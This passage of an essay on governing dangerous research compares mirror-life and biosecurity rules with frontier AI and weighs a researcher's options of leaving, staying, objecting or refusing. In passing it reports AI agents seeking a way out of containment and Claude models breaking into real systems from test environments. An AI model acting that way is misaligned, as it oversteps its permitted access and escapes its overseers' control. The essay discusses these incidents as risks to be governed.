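Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might kill on an enormous scale. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops.

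Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. She and her colleagues thought that building one would take at least ten years. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them good medicines.

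Scientists and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to put this into practice. The American policy of July 2026 then barred federal agencies from funding work on mirror organisms. Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against creating them. Scientists disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage.

They also disagree about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, could help produce drugs, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

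### Rules in chemistry and biology

Chemists and biologists have also written general rules for research that could do serious harm. In 2015 a group of chemists from more than 20 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their work to benefit humanity, and supervisors are responsible for ensuring that their staff don't use chemicals or equipment for destructive ends. The guidelines have no penalties, although the Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections.

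The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, written by Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies, are more specific about research. Under them, scientists should look for possible harm at every stage of a project, weigh it against the benefits, and consider the risks of publishing. This collaboration between Chinese and American institutions is encouraging for anyone who hopes the two countries will agree on AI, though voluntary principles are far easier to agree on than inspections.

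Germany has gone furthest in setting up institutions to apply such principles. In 2014 its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, published recommendations on security-relevant research in every field. The German Ethics Council had just called for a law, but the two organisations preferred to rely on scientists' own judgement, backed by local ethics committees. More than 100 universities and institutes have set up a committee or appointed someone to do the same work. A researcher who sees a serious risk can ask the local committee for advice before starting. Under the recommendations, researchers may sometimes have to abandon a project even when it's legal.

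Despite their different subjects, these rules and the American policy lead researchers through much the same procedure:

1. Identify the concern before the work starts, and keep looking for it as results come in.
2. Weigh the possible harm against the expected benefit, with help from people who have nothing to gain.
3. Change the design so that the experiment answers the same question with less danger.
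4. Decide what to publish, to whom and in how much detail.
5. Stop if no acceptable version remains.

Suppose Dana wants to test a training method that might let a model improve itself. The model could gain unexpected abilities and escape. Dana could instead use a small model on isolated computers, then warn other companies about any danger without telling them how to reproduce the method. Dana should drop the experiment if it requires a model too powerful to contain.

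The American policy requires each institution that does potentially dangerous work to have a review group of at least five experts without conflicts of interest. The national review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be of a forbidden kind, the researchers must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they don't recognise and report it, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. By comparison, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

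Like the codes of computing and engineering, the procedure doesn't specify how much benefit justifies how much risk. It also examines one project at a time, so a committee could approve a hundred small, individually harmless advances in AI without anyone having approved the superintelligence they made possible.

### What carries over to AI

How well other sciences' approaches would work for AI depends partly on how many people have to agree, how much money is at stake, how easy it is to define the forbidden work, and where the danger comes from.

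| Research | Who had to agree | Money at stake | Ease of definition | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Hopes of nuclear power | Easy | Deliberate use |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratories mostly funded by NIH | Little at first | Fairly easy | Accident |
| Engineered flu, 2012 | A few dozen leading researchers | Little | Hard at the edges | Accident and misuse |
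| Mirror life, 2024 | A few laboratories and their funders | Little | Easy, except for early steps | The organism itself |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies in at least two countries | Enormous | Hard | Misuse and the system itself |

Coordination should be easier in AI in one respect, because fewer companies can train a frontier model than laboratories could splice genes in 1974. But Joliot's refusal shows that one member can still make a small group's agreement fail. He doubted that the others would keep their results secret, and he had no way to check. AI companies could reduce similar doubts by letting outside inspectors see what they are training.

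Defining the work is harder. A mirror bacterium either exists or doesn't, but nobody can point to the moment when a model becomes a superintelligence. A broad definition can halt research like the suspended tuberculosis projects, and a narrow one can be just as bad if it misses the danger. Limits on computing power, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, are measurable, though better algorithms would gradually weaken them. The American policy on dangerous biology avoids part of this problem by exempting purely computational research, unless a foreign institution or person on a restricted list is involved. Designing a dangerous germ on a computer doesn't produce the germ, whereas an AI program may itself be dangerous.

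Secrecy can keep a weapon from an enemy, and it might keep a powerful training method from terrorists. But it doesn't protect people from a system that its own makers can't control, and it can make that danger worse, because outsiders can't find mistakes in work they never see. Szilard's methods therefore suit the risk of misuse much better than the risk Dana fears, that superintelligence would escape human control.

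Graded containment seems more promising, and it resembles the AI companies' safety policies, in which they promise stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. But the Asilomar scheme relied heavily on organisms that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, such as weakened bacteria. These don't search for a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents did. The nearest AI equivalent would be a model without the skills it needs to survive on its own, such as writing software and planning ahead, but those are the skills customers pay for.

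Mirror life is the closest match to AI because the organism itself is dangerous, and even a careful, well-meaning creator might be unable to control it. The scientists involved chose to stop long before they could build it. They could still get most of the hoped-for benefits from mirror molecules, which don't reproduce. The AI equivalent would be to develop narrow systems for medicine and science without building superintelligence. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much narrow systems can achieve.

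The biggest difference between AI and these other fields is who funds the research. NIH could enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines because it paid for most of the research. The American policy of 2026 also relies on control over funding, and it states that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so no agency can restrain it by withholding grants. In interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, one expert said that in AI "self-governance is the only thing that seems to be happening". Another compared leaving control to the experts with putting foxes in charge of the chicken coop.

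In 1940 Szilard suggested a special fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who held back their papers, because they were giving up a chance to build a reputation. A similar fund for AI researchers would have to compete with signing bonuses of $100 million.

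## What a researcher can do by staying, objecting, refusing or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation goes wrong. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but if the people who care most about a problem leave first, nobody remains to complain about it.

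Exit doesn't protect people from an organisation whose output affects everybody. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live among people who went there. Similarly, Dana, the capabilities researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, can leave a frontier company but can't escape what it builds. Hirschman thought that people leaving such an organisation should resign in protest and continue the fight from outside. A researcher can also keep the job but refuse some of the work.

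### Leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported.

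Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put Coxon's audience at 100 million people after two days. After five days, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views, but few warnings about AI have reached so many people. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, public attention to the danger surged, then grew further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. Coxon was not solely responsible for those calls, since the attack on Hugging Face and the July statement on slowing development came first. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but he then proposed a plan under which the company would keep building.

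Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. His warning was therefore a well-informed prediction rather than a report of wrongdoing. It cost him his Anthropic shares, which would have vested two months later. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company at least as harshly.

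Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. Benton doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose more about near misses and their progress towards self-improving AI. His route attracts much less attention than Coxon's, but he can keep using his expertise, and outside evaluators are starting to get the kind of access that employees have.

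On Dana's figures, the public effect of a resignation could matter much more than the lost work. If Dana is 90 percent replaceable and would otherwise bring superintelligence forward by a day, leaving lowers the extinction risk by about 0.00014 percentage points. Suppose instead that a public resignation raised the chance of a law delaying superintelligence by five years, but only by one in a thousand. Five years of delay would lower the risk by 2.5 points, so the expected reduction is

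0.001 × 2.5 = 0.0025 percentage points

or about 18 times as much. One in a thousand may be far too generous for a researcher nobody has heard of, and a second or tenth resignation is less newsworthy than the first.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that neither the companies nor their governments are prepared to build advanced AI safely, and that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He admits there are "real reasons to continue", above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay.

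Researchers who leave could join LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero makes Bengio's advice more practical, but it also gives him an interest in recruiting people. He says that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, which is a stronger claim than his case requires. Taken literally, it is stricter than the limit Adrian Kent proposed for particle colliders, and a researcher could reject it and still find a 10 percent risk intolerable.

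Leaving is harder for some people than for others. A researcher on an American H-1B visa who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave the country. Everyone who leaves also loses access to inside information, and what they already know quickly goes out of date. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. A resignation has probably failed if the company has filled the post, the publicity has faded and the former employee is still warning about systems the company retired long ago.

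### Staying

Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, remains at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Hubinger also said the company isn't clearly on track to find a plan for aligning superintelligence. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity, noting that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade and started long before there was money in language models.

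Hubinger's public agreement made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. A company can call a former employee disgruntled or misinformed, but it can't easily say that about the person who leads its alignment science. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit drew attention to the warning, which Hubinger then confirmed through voice. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had already left, nobody inside the company could have confirmed it.

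The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the fullest arguments for joining a frontier AI company despite believing that its work endangers everyone. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains why he left a charitable funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't think cures and economic growth currently justify building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it instead.

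He joined anyway because frontier companies can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of danger and adopting good practices that others copy. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He doesn't consider that question decisive, because a person can do good work at a harmful institution. But he accepts that an employee usually strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so anyone who uses this argument needs a specific reason to think their own work is an exception. He is also wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

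Bengio objects that safety efforts can clash with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. Safety work that serves that aim can create a different problem by bringing the release forward. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. The work was partly safety research, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm.

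On Dana's figures, it doesn't take much acceleration to cancel a safety gain. Bringing superintelligence forward by a week adds

0.5 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.01 percentage points

of extinction risk. A safety method that removed 0.01 points but also made models easier to sell, and so brought superintelligence forward by a week, would leave the risk where it was. This is no reason to avoid all safety research, because some of it, such as testing whether models deceive people, can also delay a release. It is a reason to ask how the company will use each result.

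Researchers who stay can also overestimate their influence. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and could therefore be discounted. Their presence also reassured the others that someone had argued the opposite case. The worse the war went, the more important these officials thought it was to stay. The same could happen at an AI company, with growing danger making every safety researcher feel more necessary. A researcher who can't name a decision that their presence changed probably has less influence than they think.

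### Objecting

Some people who worked for frontier AI companies, or had done so in the past, signed an open letter in June 2024 called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary by AI for Less Suffering, the signatories wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up anonymous reporting, allow open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other methods fail. The Hill quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

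California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

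This protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include a capabilities researcher like Dana. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law. Neither law clearly protects someone who posts on X. Coxon's main complaint, that companies are racing towards something they can't control, might also be too general to count as a specific danger.

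European Union whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. A bill introduced by US Senator Chuck Grassley in 2025 would extend federal whistleblower protection to more AI workers. But laws against retaliation mostly help after an employer has retaliated, and a court can't easily restore a reputation or determine why someone wasn't promoted.

Colleagues can protect one another by objecting together. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the 1,134 people who had signed the July statement by the day it came out, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all signed, agreeing on the need for a brake, but later made different choices about their jobs. Although Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed too, 267 people withheld their names, some presumably because they still feared consequences at work.

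Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter's signatories wanted international preparations for a slowdown, not an immediate slowdown. This modest request helped attract people who disagreed about the present danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. The request's modesty also made it easy for executives to support the statement without changing anything. The White House accord that followed in September covers audits and internal controls, well short of what the signatories requested.

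A collective threat to leave has much more force than an individual one. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. But they were acting to restore a chief executive, and many of them had shares they were about to sell at a high price. Nobody has yet organised a threat on that scale to stop a dangerous training run.

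The clearest sign that an objection has failed is that managers agree with it but change nothing. Managers who argue back may at least be thinking about the problem. If managers keep praising the objector's courage but go ahead with the next training run unchanged, the objector needs another method.

### Refusing

A researcher can refuse by declining a project, moving from capabilities to safety research, or keeping a dangerous result to themselves. Refusal has changed company policy before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military use AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest restrained Google for several years, but development continued elsewhere. Palantir, a defence contractor, reportedly took over the work, and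 Google dropped its promise in 2025.

Withholding work is easiest for academics, who choose what they publish. Joseph Redmon, who created a popular system for recognising objects in images, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped such research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other researchers published an improved version of his system two months later. Secrecy can last longer when fewer people can repeat the work, as it did with some wartime measurements in nuclear physics.

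Dana has less freedom to withhold results. Discoveries made at work normally belong to the employer, and a frontier company may keep them from the public anyway. Dana could decline to pursue an idea, but hiding a finished result would probably breach the employment contract. It would also prevent safety colleagues from preparing for the result. In most of the United States, a company can legally fire someone for refusing a lawful assignment.

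A transfer to a safety team is usually less confrontational. It ends Dana's direct contribution to capabilities but preserves access, so it has some of the advantages of both leaving and staying. The transfer has failed if Dana ends up doing the same work under a new title, for example if managers judge Dana's results by how much they improve sales. Refusing a single project has failed if a colleague takes it over the next day and no one has to explain why Dana objected.

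### How judgement goes wrong

Bengio argues against staying mainly from his own past. For years, he writes, he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". To keep doing work he loved, he told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would deal with it in time. After ChatGPT, he could no longer believe this. Altman seems to have needed a shock as well. Axios reported that he called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Waiting for a shock is a poor way to learn about extinction risk, because the event that convinces people could be the extinction itself.

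A researcher could test the case for staying by writing it down, replacing their employer's name with that of the company they trust least, and seeing whether they still find it convincing. For example, "We have to be at the frontier to influence it" sounds less convincing when a reckless rival says it.

Coxon thought fatalism kept many of his colleagues in their jobs. Bengio quotes his description of an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race as a fact and tried only to make their own work safe. He also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Fatalists mistake being unable to stop the race alone for being unable to affect it at all. People are also more likely to be fatalistic when they don't know what their colleagues think. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature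 on the July statement that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that the others want to slow down. An anonymous survey inside a company could help in the same way.

Shares are a more measurable source of bias, and they can easily outweigh a researcher's own interest in survival. Suppose Dana owns $5 million in company shares. A year's delay across the industry would lower Dana's own risk of death by half a percentage point. At the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, that is worth

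0.5% × $10 million = $50,000

so a delay that reduced the share price by more than 1 percent would leave Dana worse off, if Dana cared only about money and survival. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gives many of its staff a great deal to lose.

Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about whether owning shares in an AI company affects employees' judgment about safety. One thought that people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they find that it isn't. An Anthropic employee answered that he had never thought about his shares when arguing for costly safety measures, and that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know influenced him far more. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that affects their decisions. The employee is probably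 right that social pressure is powerful, but that is a second source of bias and doesn't show that the shares are harmless.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and keep reconsidering, partly for the sake of donations, his family and the freedom to choose his next job. Pledging shares to charity, as one employee had done, removes much of the selfish motive, but a donor who hopes to save lives with the money still wants the share price to rise. Companies could avoid more of the conflict by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. Employees can also keep their living costs low enough to afford to resign.

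Fear can also distort judgement, especially among people who spend all day with others who share it. Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from problems that people already know how to fix. The security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argue this more mildly. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits thinks the incidents so far are mostly security failures, and that better security may be a more achievable place to start than alignment. In three of Anthropic's cases, Claude models broke into real systems after someone mistakenly left their test environment connected to the internet, an error that people can fix without a theory of superintelligence.

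Dinaburg doesn't claim to know how the larger danger will develop, and one of his peers is less reassuring. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that thousands of coordinated agents would eventually find a way through. Anthropic, too, blamed its incidents mainly on operations at first, but put more emphasis on the models' own recklessness after finding a fourth incident. The security experts' view is most useful to Dana as advice about what to object to. The objection "This test environment is connected to the internet" is easier to act on than the warning "superintelligence might kill us all", and it is closer to the specific danger that whistleblower laws cover.

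### Deciding in advance

Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project when his reason for joining it disappeared, while colleagues who had joined for the same reason found new reasons to stay. A researcher who writes down their reason for doing the work, and what would make it no longer hold, is less likely to replace it with another without noticing.

Carlsmith has said publicly what might lead him to leave Anthropic. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he would need approval for writing about his work there but could otherwise write freely about AI. He said that losing the ability to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be "a strong reason to leave", and that he would admit his mistake and go if he concluded that joining had been wrong. The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second depends on his future judgement, which he acknowledged the company's culture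 might change.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, was asked when he would stop if he ran an AI company. He said he wouldn't want to take part if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade others to stop, and he didn't think he could draw the line in advance. His answer is honest about the politics, but it postpones the decision in the most likely case until the pressure is greatest. A researcher can instead set a condition that triggers a review with an outsider, so that a false alarm doesn't force a resignation.

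### Dana's choice

Dana's choice depends first on what Dana thinks AI would achieve. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths and only living people count, launching now is slightly better by Dana's figures. Dana could then cite those figures to defend staying in capabilities research, though the people at risk still wouldn't have consented. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the same research causes more deaths than it prevents, and staying would need to bring some other benefit that outweighs them.

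A transfer to safety might give Dana a reason to stay, particularly if the job involved tests that would actually stop a release. If Dana has a manager's trust and knows of a specific danger, objecting first would use influence that Dana would lose by leaving. If managers have ignored three such objections, that influence may not exist. Someone with relevant skills and enough savings could leave for an evaluator like METR, and a public resignation would suit someone with something new to say. Dana could also act in stages, since it is usually easier to resign after objecting than to return after resigning. But each stage takes time, during which Dana's work continues.

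Whichever option Dana chooses, a list of conditions could look like this:

| What happens | What Dana has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Managers leave serious risk estimates out of a safety report | Object in writing and refuse to endorse it |
| The company starts automating the design of its next model without outside review | Refuse to work on that project |
| A year passes and Dana can't name a decision that Dana changed | Apply for jobs elsewhere |
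| The company decides to launch a superintelligence that nobody can show is safe | Leave and warn the authorities |
| Strong new evidence cuts Dana's estimate below 1 percent | Reconsider every condition above |

Another researcher might reasonably choose different conditions. The last condition matters because a list containing only reasons to leave would also be biased. Dana could give a copy of the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and ask to go through it together every six months.
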